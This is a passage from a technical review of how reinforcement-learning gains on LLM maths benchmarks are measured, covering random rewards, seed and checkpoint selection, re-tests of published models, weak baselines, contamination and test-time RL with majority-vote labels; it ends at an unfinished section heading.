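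The prompt affects scores even when it contains no maths question. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Scores changed by more than ten points in half of the 32 runs, rising in four and falling in 12. When they also removed the instruction, none of 32 runs had a change that large. With the instruction, one of eight Llama-3.1-8B runs rose from about 25% to 64%, although the average fell. If gains on Llama are that rare, an experiment with one or two runs will usually miss them.

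#### The same answers, two different learners

In the experiments so far, stronger models also wrote better answers to train on. To separate the effects of model strength and answer quality, Mao and colleagues took one checkpoint from the end of pre-training and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 questions. The researchers then trained each checkpoint on each set of answers, with identical coin-toss rewards and no clipping. They ran the procedure 16 times.

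| Answers written by | Model trained | Score before (%) | Mean gain | Median final score (%) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5 | +0.6 | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | +4.5 | 11.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5 | +2.9 | 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | +13.7 | 19.0 | 57.0 |

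The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. Answer quality can't explain the difference, since both learners saw the same answers. Chen and colleagues' explanation, that strong models do better because they write fewer wrong answers, is therefore incomplete.

However, only one of the six statistical tests planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It concerned the size of the change, whether up or down, in models trained on the pre-training checkpoint's answers. The firmest result is therefore that the mid-training checkpoint's score changes more, which is a weaker claim than that it improves more. The strongest evidence for a real average gain is in the last row, where the gain of 13.7 points is more than three times the standard error of about 4.1.

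The marking rule affects all of these numbers. Some models answer the question, then invent another and keep writing, and the marking program may take a number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the untrained pre-training checkpoint scored 41.5% instead of 2.5%, compared with 14.5% for the mid-training checkpoint. Under this rule, the pre-training checkpoint got worse with training, while the mid-training one rose to 38% or 39%. The two checkpoints still respond differently to training, but much of the pre-training checkpoint's apparent lack of ability came from its failure to stop after answering.

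#### A best run of 80% and a mean gain of 4.5 points

In the best of the experiment's 16 runs, the score rose from 13.5% to 80.0% using answers written by a model that itself scored 2.5%. Nine runs ended below 13.5%, and without the best run the mean gain would be 0.4 points instead of 4.5. The mean gain across all 16 runs has a standard error of about 5.3 points, so the true average effect could be zero.

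The mean estimates what to expect from doing the training once, which is what readers want to know about a proposed method and how Mao and colleagues define reachability. The maximum is a test of whether this training can ever take this model to a high score. One success shows that it can, but gives little information about how often it does. With one success in 16 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 30%. Comparing the best of eight runs with the best of four also favours the method that had eight.

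A score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the best model here is much better than the others on problems of this kind. Testing it again would give about the same score, although training again with a new seed would probably give a different one. The 20 checkpoints, by contrast, were equally good, and the best score among them was due to random measurement error.

Finding the best model also requires an answer key. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of $N$ finished models gives at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information about the right answers, which is four bits for 16 runs. Here, those four bits make the difference between a typical score of 11.5% and one of 80%. A researcher who reported only the best seed could claim that training with random rewards adds 66 points.

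Choosing checkpoints within a run has a similar effect. Mao and colleagues made 96 ordinary random-reward runs from 12 mid-training checkpoints. Of these runs, 35 scored at least 50% at some scheduled evaluation, but only 15 did at the final step. The average gain over all 96 runs was 3.7 points.

### Which explanation covers which observation

| Observation | Clipping | Leaked questions | Starting model's habits |
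|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards help Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gain mostly disappears on AIME 2025 and RandomCalculation | No | Yes | Partly |
| Minerva Math improves although Qwen can't complete its questions | Partly | No | Yes |
| A Python opening or placeholder Latin helps without training | No | No | Yes |
| OLMo-2 gains on new problems, even without clipping | No | No | Yes |
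| The same training helps with one seed and hurts with another | No | No | Partly |

The three explanations can all apply to the same training run. When rewards are random, clipping pushes the model towards what it already tends to do, and Qwen models already tend to write Python and recall leaked answers. All three probably contribute to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes.

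The starting model accounts for the most rows partly because it is the vaguest explanation. Reachability is a name for the differences between checkpoints and a way to measure them, but it doesn't predict them. The OLMo-2 checkpoint at 5 billion tokens of mid-training gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards. The checkpoint at 13 billion tokens, which started from a higher score, lost 11.8 points.

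## Published models tested again: baselines, seeds and a newer exam

Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded 17 published models trained with reinforcement learning, along with the models they started from, and gave them all the same exams under the same conditions. Re-testing can reveal when a reported gain came from a lucky set of answers or a badly measured starting model. A newer exam can also show whether the gain extends to problems that didn't exist when the researchers were making their choices. Re-testing can't remove the effect of luck in training, because the finished model doesn't change.

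### How much a score moves when the model stays the same

Before the re-test, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much testing conditions affect scores. They used nine models: two that DeepSeek had trained on its own long solutions, five reinforcement-learning versions of the smaller of these, and two 7B models trained to imitate DeepSeek's solutions. Scores varied widely across 20 sampling seeds, but averages over around ten runs were much steadier, and the team recommends at least that many.

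They also ran the same models on five computing clusters. On AIME 2024, scores varied between clusters by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model (one of the five reinforcement-learning versions) and by up to 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently, which can change a token the model produces. In an answer of ten thousand tokens, one changed token can change the rest of the solution.

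Part of this hardware effect is probably sampling noise. If each cluster's score was an average over ten seeds, their default, the highest and lowest of five such averages would differ by about four points even on identical machines. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, averaged 64 answers per problem and found smaller effects. Scores moved by at most 1.4 points when they repeated a test under identical conditions, and by less than two when they split a model across two processors instead of running it on one.

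| What changed | Largest shift in score (points) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Top-p, which cuts off unlikely tokens | 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computing cluster | 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Testing software | 4.5 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Version of the AIME file | 3.9 | Sun and colleagues |
| Instruction before or after the question | under 2 | Sun and colleagues |

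The software comparison used only two models with three seeds each. One model scored 26.6% with both programs. The second scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice of AIME file can also affect scores, because some questions come with a diagram that some files describe in drawing code and others leave out. Models usually did better with the full description.

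The answer length limit and the prompt also affect the score. A low limit cuts off long solutions before they reach an answer. Instruction-trained models did best with their own chat template plus a maths prompt, but a base model such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore favour the trained model over the base model.

Averaging scores over repeated runs helps only if the runs differ. Sun and colleagues fixed the seed and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answer each question repeatedly. In 37 of 48 tests, the score after the first run matched the final score, because the same seed kept producing the same answers. An average over 16 runs with the same seed may therefore be no more reliable than a single run.

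### The standardized re-test

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the models on one type of rented machine with one testing program. They ran ten sampling seeds on the two AIMEs and the AMC, and three on the larger exams. Models built on Qwen2.5-Math could write up to 4,096 tokens per answer and the others up to 32,768. They gave each model the temperature and prompt that suited it best.

The table shows each model's gain over its starting model in percentage points, with the sampling standard error in brackets. The first four models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, 22.3% on AIME 2025 and 84.9% on MATH-500. The last three started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 20.7%, 8.7% and 64.3% on the same three tests.

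| Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 (2.1) | +2.4 (2.6) | −0.7 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 (2.3) | +1.7 (2.6) | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 (2.0) | +4.7 (2.0) | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 (2.6) | +8.0 (2.1) | +2.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | +2.0 (2.0) | +2.0 (1.6) | +12.6 |
| LIMR | +10.0 (1.6) | −0.9 (1.6) | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | +7.3 (1.6) | +0.1 (1.5) | +15.1 |

The original table has plus-minus figures instead, for instance 30.7 ± 3.2 for LIMR on AIME 2024. These are standard deviations between single runs of one finished model. The average of ten runs is steadier by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, so the standard error of a gain is

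$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{before}}^2+s_{\text{after}}^2}{10}}$$

where $s_{\text{before}}$ and $s_{\text{after}}$ are the two plus-minus figures. For LIMR, these are 3.8 and 3.2, which gives 1.6 points.

One of Hochlehnert and colleagues' main conclusions is that most of the models built on DeepSeek's 1.5B model didn't significantly improve on it. They illustrate this by showing that the newer models' scores lie within the range of the original model's single runs. But each of those scores is an average of ten runs, and an average can lie well inside that range and still be clearly higher than the original model's average. STILL-3, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR all gained more than two standard errors on AIME 2024, but only FastCuRL and DeepScaleR did so on AIME 2025.

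The plus-minus figures also don't account for variation from the examiners' choice of 30 problems. They don't cover variation between training runs either, because the table has only one finished model per method. A second LIMR run might have scored noticeably differently.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-tested many of the same models with 32 answers per problem. Their results can be compared with the published scores on AIME 2024.

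| Model | Published score (%) | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (start) | 28.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Open-RS3 scored about the same as its starting model in both re-tests. Its published score of 46.7% means it solved 14 of 30 problems, but single runs in the first re-test averaged 29.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A run like these would almost never reach 46.7%, so the published score was probably the best of many runs or came from different settings.

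Tu and colleagues compare published scores with re-test scores for seven models on AIME 2024. The published score is higher for six of them, and the average gap across all seven is 5.2 points. On the AMC, they compare two models, whose published scores are lower than the re-test scores by five and six points. Many groups tracked AIME 2024 closely, so selection on that exam would produce this pattern. But Tu and colleagues warn that the gaps also reflect different metrics and decoding settings.

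The re-tests sometimes give different results. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points in one and 0.3 in the other. Standardizing the conditions makes models comparable within a study, but the chosen conditions still affect the result.

### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

LIMR and Oat-Zero both improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. LIMR comes closer to few-problem training, with a training set only slightly larger than a thousand problems. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, started with 8,523 competition problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all of them. They then kept the problems whose success rate rose in step with the model's average. If $r_i^k$ is the reward on problem $i$ in pass $k$ through the data, and $\bar r^k$ is the average over all problems, the score is

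$$s_i = 1-\frac{\sum_k (r_i^k-\bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1-\bar r^k)^2}$$

A problem that follows the average exactly scores 1, and one that the model always solves scores 0. Li and colleagues kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6. The formula uses no test scores, but they don't explain how they chose 0.6.

In their own tests, training on the selected problems worked as well as training on the full set. Both gave 32.5% on AIME 2024, and on MATH-500 the selected problems gave 78.0% and the full set 76.6%. A random set of 1,389 problems gave only 25.8% and 66.0%. The selected problems' 12-point lead over the random set on MATH-500 is far larger than sampling noise, though it comes from a single training run on each set. Their 1.4-point lead over the full set is a difference of seven questions. Li and colleagues argue that good results on both AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rule out overfitting to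 a single dataset. But both exams are older than the model, so their questions may have leaked into its training data.

When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested LIMR, it scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, up from its base model's 20.7%, and 7.8% on AIME 2025, down from 8.7%. Oat-Zero, which another group trained from the same base model, scored 28.0% and 8.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this pattern a troubling sign of overfitting. Overfitting through evaluation reuse is only one of several possible causes.

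#### A harder exam

AIME 2025 was harder than AIME 2024 for most of the models in the re-test, including models with no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 52.3% on the 2024 exam and 39.0% on the 2025 exam. A lower score on the newer exam is therefore not evidence of overfitting by itself, and it is better to compare gains than scores.

Gains may also be smaller on a harder exam. On AIME 2024, LIMR's odds of a right answer rose from 0.26 to 0.44, a factor of 1.7. If training had multiplied the odds by the same factor on AIME 2025, LIMR's score there would have risen from 8.7% to 13.9%, a gain of about five points, compared with ten on AIME 2024. The score actually fell by 0.9 points, so difficulty probably explains only about half of the difference between the gains on the two exams.

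Hard problems can also cause more unfinished answers. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a model that scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% on AIME 2025. It finished fewer of the new problems, but every answer it finished was correct. Unfinished answers are unlikely to be the main cause of Oat-Zero's drop, because its typical answer in Tu and colleagues' re-test was about 1,030 tokens on AIME 2024 and 1,180 on AIME 2025, far below the limit of 4,096.

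#### Thirty different problems

The 2024 exam may also have happened to contain problems that suited LIMR. Its ten-point gain there amounts to solving three more problems. If the gain came from six problems on which the chance of success rose by 50 percentage points each, chance variation in the choice of problems would contribute a standard error of about 3.7 points to the gain on each exam. Combining this with the sampling noise gives a standard error of 5.6 points for the difference between the two gains. The observed difference is 10.9 points, or about two standard errors.

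Oat-Zero showed the same contrast, but it started from the same model and was tested on the same exams, so its result is weak evidence that the contrast would appear on other exams.

#### Leaked answers

In the re-test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own instruction-trained version, matches or beats LIMR on five of the six exams but trails it by 15 points on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 is also the only exam on which the base model beats the instruction-trained one, by five points. Tu and colleagues found the same reversal between these two models.

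Leaked answers are probably the best single explanation for the contrast, but the re-test doesn't demonstrate this directly. In the completion tests, the base model could reproduce part of AIME 2024 but none of AIME 2025. Training could make it better at retrieving the answers it had seen, which would help only on the older exam.

#### Evaluation reuse

Li and colleagues report LIMR's results on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. In the re-test, LIMR also gained 17.6 points on Minerva Math and 10.3 on OlympiadBench, neither of which appears in their paper. Most of its improvement therefore can't be adaptive overfitting to the exams they reported, although it could include format correction. Reuse may still have raised the AIME 2024 score. The re-test could also have raised AIME 2024 scores a little, because Hochlehnert and colleagues had run their temperature experiments on that exam and not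 on AIME 2025.

#### A gain that carried over

DeepScaleR's score rose from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 problems, including AIME problems up to 2023, and checked the training data for overlap with the test exams. They also tracked its AIME 2024 score throughout training, so they could have overfit to that exam.

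Their published score of 43.1% is 4.6 to 6.1 points higher than the scores in the two re-tests. If they chose the released checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, with 16 answers per problem, that choice could have added about three points to the published score. The remaining gain also appears on the newer exam, AIME 2025. Its size there is uncertain, because another table by Hochlehnert and colleagues gives 4.4 points instead of 8.0, and Tu and colleagues measured 6.5.

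DeepScaleR shows that a gain can be partly inflated and partly real. It also complicates the contamination explanation, because its starting model was built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and may have inherited some of the same leaked questions. But it isn't directly comparable with LIMR, since it used about 30 times as many problems and a starting model that already wrote long solutions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that imitation generalizes better than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker, which learned from DeepSeek's solutions, beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by about 18 points on both AIMEs. However, those solutions came from a much stronger model, while LIMR's reinforcement learning used only rewards for its own answers. Imitation can also overfit. OpenThinker2 scored much higher than OpenThinker on both AIMEs but seven points lower on MATH-500 and nine points lower on OlympiadBench. The OpenThinker2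 announcement left out those last two exams, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the developers had fitted the training data to the exams they did report.

### Starting scores in seven papers

In their 2025 post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers. They compared the score each paper reported for its model before training with scores that others had measured for the same model. Unlike a re-test, this check doesn't require the trained model. They found that the starting scores in most of the papers were far too low, and that in several cases the trained model scored below a properly measured starting model.

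The random-reward experiment by Shao and colleagues used about 49% as the starting score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Against the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct labels falls from 29.1 to 14.2. The model trained on the format reward finished at 63.2%, which is 1.1 points below that baseline.

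The table lists the suspected problem in each paper, as reported in *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a secondary summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes. Listing a criticism here doesn't mean it is correct.

| Paper | What the training rewards | Suspected problem with the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards* | Random, wrong or correct answers | Far below other measurements |
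| *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* | Confident answers | Lost marks for answer format on school word problems |
| The one-example paper by Wang and colleagues | Correct answers to one problem | Low temperature and differing test conditions |
| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | The model's certainty | No examples in the prompt and a poor answer format |
| *VeriFree* | A high probability for the reference answer | Temperature of zero, against the model's documentation |
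| *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* | Less varied output | Very low temperature |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Agreement between the model's own answers | Different temperature or prompt |

According to the summary, only about five points of the gains in *Spurious Rewards* remain. That is roughly right for random rewards but much too low for correct labels.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that some of their comparisons are uneven. The reference scores they take from Alibaba come from few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples, while several of the papers used prompts without any. They accept this because they think a method that improves reasoning should beat few-shot prompting anyway.

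#### Would a better test raise both scores?

A reader of the post objected that comparing a model's starting score in one test setup with its trained score in another doesn't measure the gain from training. A better setup might add 15 points to every model's score, both before and after training, and the original gain would then be correct. Someone would have to run both models in the same setup to find out.

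Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They pointed to two other papers that had also measured about 64% for the untrained 7B model. They mainly argued that if better decoding settings alone can raise a score, it is doubtful that training improved the model's reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers had provided too little evidence for their claims, a weaker criticism than saying the claims are false.

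The trained LIMR and DeepScaleR models were available, so the objection can be tested on them. The table compares the published scores with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. The DeepScaleR rows average the five exams that Luo and colleagues used.

| Model and test | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR, MATH-500, published | 52.4 | 78.0 | 25.6 |
| LIMR, MATH-500, re-test | 64.3 | 76.5 | 12.2 |
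| DeepScaleR, five exams, published | 48.9 | 57.0 | 8.1 |
| DeepScaleR, five exams, re-test | 53.6 | 57.5 | 3.9 |

In both cases, the re-test raised the starting score by several points and left the trained score almost unchanged, so the gain fell by about half. This would be expected if training had already fixed the problems that a better setup avoids. For example, a model that always puts its answer in the right place gains little from a less strict marking program. The two cases support Chandak and colleagues, but the fraction of the gain lost may differ in the seven papers they examined.

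Even the corrected baselines are uncertain, especially for the 1.5B model used in one-example training. These baselines are percentage scores on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning.

| Measured by | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (one-example training) | 36.0 | 51.0 |
| Shao and colleagues | – | 49.4 |
| Li and colleagues | – | 52.4 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 51.7 | 64.3 |
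| Tu and colleagues | 66.7 | 67.7 |

The three measurements of the 1.5B model span 31 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues' 51.7% also has an unusually large standard deviation of 5.5 points across three runs. Random variation in the answers to 500 independent questions would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points, so something else probably varied between the runs, such as how often the model failed to finish.

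If the untrained model can reach 66.7%, the one-example result of 73.6% is a gain of only 6.9 points, not 37.6. This subtraction is open to the same objection, since it mixes two test setups. But the result is close to the 8.6-point difference Wang and colleagues found between one-example training and format rewards in a single setup.

Models from at least one of the seven papers later became available. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, links to a collection of models, and Yan and colleagues later used one of the trained checkpoints to look for memorised answers. The 2026 ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* still measures its gains from the original starting score, although Shao and colleagues had raised that score by 19.4 points using placeholder Latin as a prompt.

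*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) proposes comparing a trained model with everything its starting model can do under different decoding settings and amounts of search, because a single default setting may hide much of the starting model's ability. This demanding standard can itself introduce selection. If researchers try 50 settings on a 30-problem exam and keep the best, they inflate the starting model's score and make a real gain look too small.

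### Re-tests in 2026

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with their starting models under the same limits on answer length. An unfinished answer earns nothing, so a model can improve either by finishing more often or by being right more often when it finishes. If $f$ is the share of answers it finishes and $q$ is the share of those that are right, its score is $fq$, and the change splits into

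$$\Delta(fq)=\underbrace{\Delta f\cdot q_{\text{after}}}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f_{\text{before}}\cdot\Delta q}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers before training and gets 70% of those right, and after training finishes 80% and gets 72% of those right. Its score rises from 42.0% to 57.6%. Of that 15.6-point gain, 14.4 points come from finishing more answers and only 1.2 from getting a larger share of the finished answers right.

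Yang also measured *reach*, the paper's term for the gain on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. To allow for chance, Yang subtracted the starting model's successes on problems that the trained model always got wrong.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the total change. Yang then selected problems on which the trained model finished more often and scored higher than the starting model at 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the trained model scored 68% and the starting model scored 44%, but the starting model's score rose to 80% when it was allowed 64,000 tokens. A short limit can thus make a starting model look much weaker than it is, even when both models have the same limit.

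With longer limits, most of the improvement came from reliability. Yang's exams included 276 recent contest problems, some published after every model in the study. Reliability added 8.1 points and finishing subtracted 1.1 where the starting models already finished at least 90% of their answers. Where they finished fewer, reliability added 3.5 points and finishing added 4.5. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce gains beyond the old benchmarks, although the averages combine the problems new to every model with the rest.

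Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four exams. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% held up after further sampling and reading. The trained models mostly became more reliable on problems their starting models could already sometimes solve. Open-RS3 showed no measurable improvement here either. Its score on physics problems changed by 0.3 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.4) at the answer limit used in its training.

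All 20 models started from ones that already wrote long solutions, such as DeepSeek's distilled models and Qwen3. The results are therefore weak evidence about LIMR or one-example training, which started from Qwen2.5-Math base models that still had basic problems with format and repetition.

*PRISM* (2026) tested two models on the 2026 AIME, which appeared after all of their training runs had ended. During reinforcement learning, the score of an 8B model from IBM's Granite family rose from about 33% to 37%, and the score of a 24B Mistral model rose from about 30% to 38%. Neither leaked questions nor earlier choices based on this exam can explain the increases. But the exam has 30 problems, so the increases amount to only about one problem for the Granite model and a little over two for the Mistral model.

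*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested three models trained with reinforcement learning on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams. With a few attempts per problem, all three beat their starting model on every exam. With 32 attempts per problem on AIME 2026, the starting model solved 11 problems at least once. One trained model also solved 11, while the other two solved nine and eight. The differences are small, but they fit Yang's finding that training mostly makes a model succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

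## Training on the test questions themselves

The re-tested models were supposed to have trained only on problems outside the exams. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (April 2025) instead trained models on an exam's questions and then reported scores on the same exam. They did this openly, and the training rewards didn't use the answer key.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), replaces the answer key with a vote:

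1. The model answers an exam question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the label, right or wrong.
3. The program keeps 32 of the 64 answers and rewards those that match the label.
4. GRPO updates the model as it would with a real answer key.
5. The updated model votes again the next time it meets the question.

Training on AIME 2024 took 80 passes through the 30 questions, or 5,120 answers per question. The table shows scores before and after training on each exam separately, averaged over 16 answers per question.

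| Model | AIME 2024 before | after | MATH-500 before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 | 15.8 | 32.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 24.0 | 55.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 | 46.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 | 10.0 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 51.0 |

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from five correct AIME answers to 13, or 43.3%, when the model always picked its most likely token. Three further runs reported in the code repository, PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), reached 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, so a lucky training seed is an unlikely explanation. Other researchers get similar gains. *CoRE* (2026), which proposes an alternative to TTRL's majority vote, measured an average gain of 20.4 points for ordinary TTRL over 42 pairs of model and benchmark.

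The starting scores are low, though. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 20.7% for the untrained 7B model on AIME 2024, which would cut the gain from 27 points to about 20. The results of training by difficulty level also suggest a faulty baseline. The untrained 1.5B model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions, compared with 22.3% of the hardest, and it wrote longer answers to the easy ones. After training on the easiest questions, its answers to them shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 and its score on them rose to 71.2%. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so much of that gain probably came from learning to finish before the limit.

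### This batch of questions, or the next one

If someone has 30 unsolved questions and wants as many right answers as possible, 40.2% is a fair measure of the method, because those questions are the whole task and the training needed no answers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this setting "fixed-set transductive" in *SERPO* and keep a separate set of questions to measure transfer.

Training on the 30 questions can directly raise the deviation, the part of the score specific to those questions, and no amount of extra sampling would reveal the increase. The score therefore doesn't support a claim about next year's exam.

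Zuo and colleagues argue that their gains are not overfitting, because a model trained on one benchmark also improved on the others. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports improvements on almost all the unseen benchmarks tested, with two smaller Qwen models. But learning to format answers correctly also carries over to other benchmarks, so this transfer is weak evidence that a model has become better at mathematics.

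Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative comparison in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. They applied TTRL to three sets of questions and tested every model on AIME 2025, which none had trained on. The scores are pass@1, in percent.

| Model | TTRL on | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | nothing | 67.4 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| | MATH training set | 75.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
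| | MATH-500 | 79.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| | AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 16.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | nothing | 63.6 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| | MATH training set | 81.1 | 16.7 | 15.6 |
| | MATH-500 | 85.7 | 17.7 | 16.5 |
| | AIME 2024 | 76.8 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

Both models scored highest on AIME 2024 after training on AIME 2024, and highest on MATH-500 after training on MATH-500. Training on the test questions raised scores three to five points more than training on the separate MATH training set, so most of the gain on MATH-500 didn't depend on having the test questions. Most of the 4B model's gain on AIME 2024 did depend on them, since its score rose 6.7 points on that exam but fell slightly on the 2025 one. The exams are small, though, and the difference between those two changes is about two problems.

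After training, the 4B model's pass@16 on AIME 2024 was also 16.7%, down from 32.4%. Since one try and 16 tries gave the same score, the model solved five questions every time and the other 25 never. Before training, it could solve nine or ten of them at least once in 16 tries. It had settled on one answer per question and could no longer solve about half of the questions it had sometimes solved before. Zhou and colleagues were promoting their own method and had less reason to tune TTRL well, but other researchers have seen similar losses. In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), TTRL lowered a 0.6B Qwen model's pass@32 on MATH-500 from 45% to 31%.

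### Beating the vote

Settling on one answer is what theory predicts. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a follow-up that shares several authors with TTRL, work out where the vote pushes the model. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, the ideal update against a fixed vote gives a new probability $p'$ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

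where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model. The odds of the winning answer grow by the same factor each round until the model gives nothing else. A single training step goes only part of the way.

If the model's answers to each question evolved separately like this, its average score would rise to the score of its initial majority vote and stop there. A model that is initially right 40% of the time, and whose majority answer is right on 70% of questions, would end at 70%. Zuo and colleagues found that models exceeded this limit. On the AMC, the 1.5B model's final average was more than 20 points above its initial majority score. The majority answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on some questions.

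Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this to what they call a "lucky hit". Early in training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer to a question is 204, and of 32 answers, four are 180, two are 204 and 26 are assorted other numbers. 180 wins the vote, but the 26 assorted answers correctly get no reward, so 81% of the rewards are correct.

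I don't think that percentage can carry much of the explanation.

GRPO gives each answer of 180 an advantage of +2.65 and every other answer −0.38. The largest advantage goes to a wrong answer, and the two right answers become less likely. *TRUER* (2026) audited the rewards in a TTRL run on MATH-500 and found that by the end of training, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. All questions share the same parameters, so training on one question changes how the model answers the others. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own rewards caused less than 1% of the change in how the model answered it. The result depends on whether the updates from different questions add up. Updates from correct labels partly share a direction. The errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated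 to each other as random rewards, so they mostly cancelled in a large batch.

They tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on other problems, using majority votes as labels. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 questions, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling would produce by chance. True labels still worked better over a whole run, raising the majority vote's score on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for voted labels.

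This explanation fits AIME 2024 less well. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step and estimate that the shared direction starts to dominate at around 40 or 50. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and TTRL goes through them 80 times. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate in such a case.

The shared lesson may also be crude. He et al. picked 32 training problems on which almost all the majority votes were wrong, and scores on AIME 2024 and the AMC still rose. Wrong votes still reward correct formatting, as do the incorrect labels in *Spurious Rewards*.

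Errors don't cancel out when many answers share the same mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes round after round, and proposes checking answers with code before the vote. Outside mathematics, *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) found that TTRL helped in some settings, performed worse than the untrained model in others, and collapsed on a task with free-form answers.

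### The oracle performance gap

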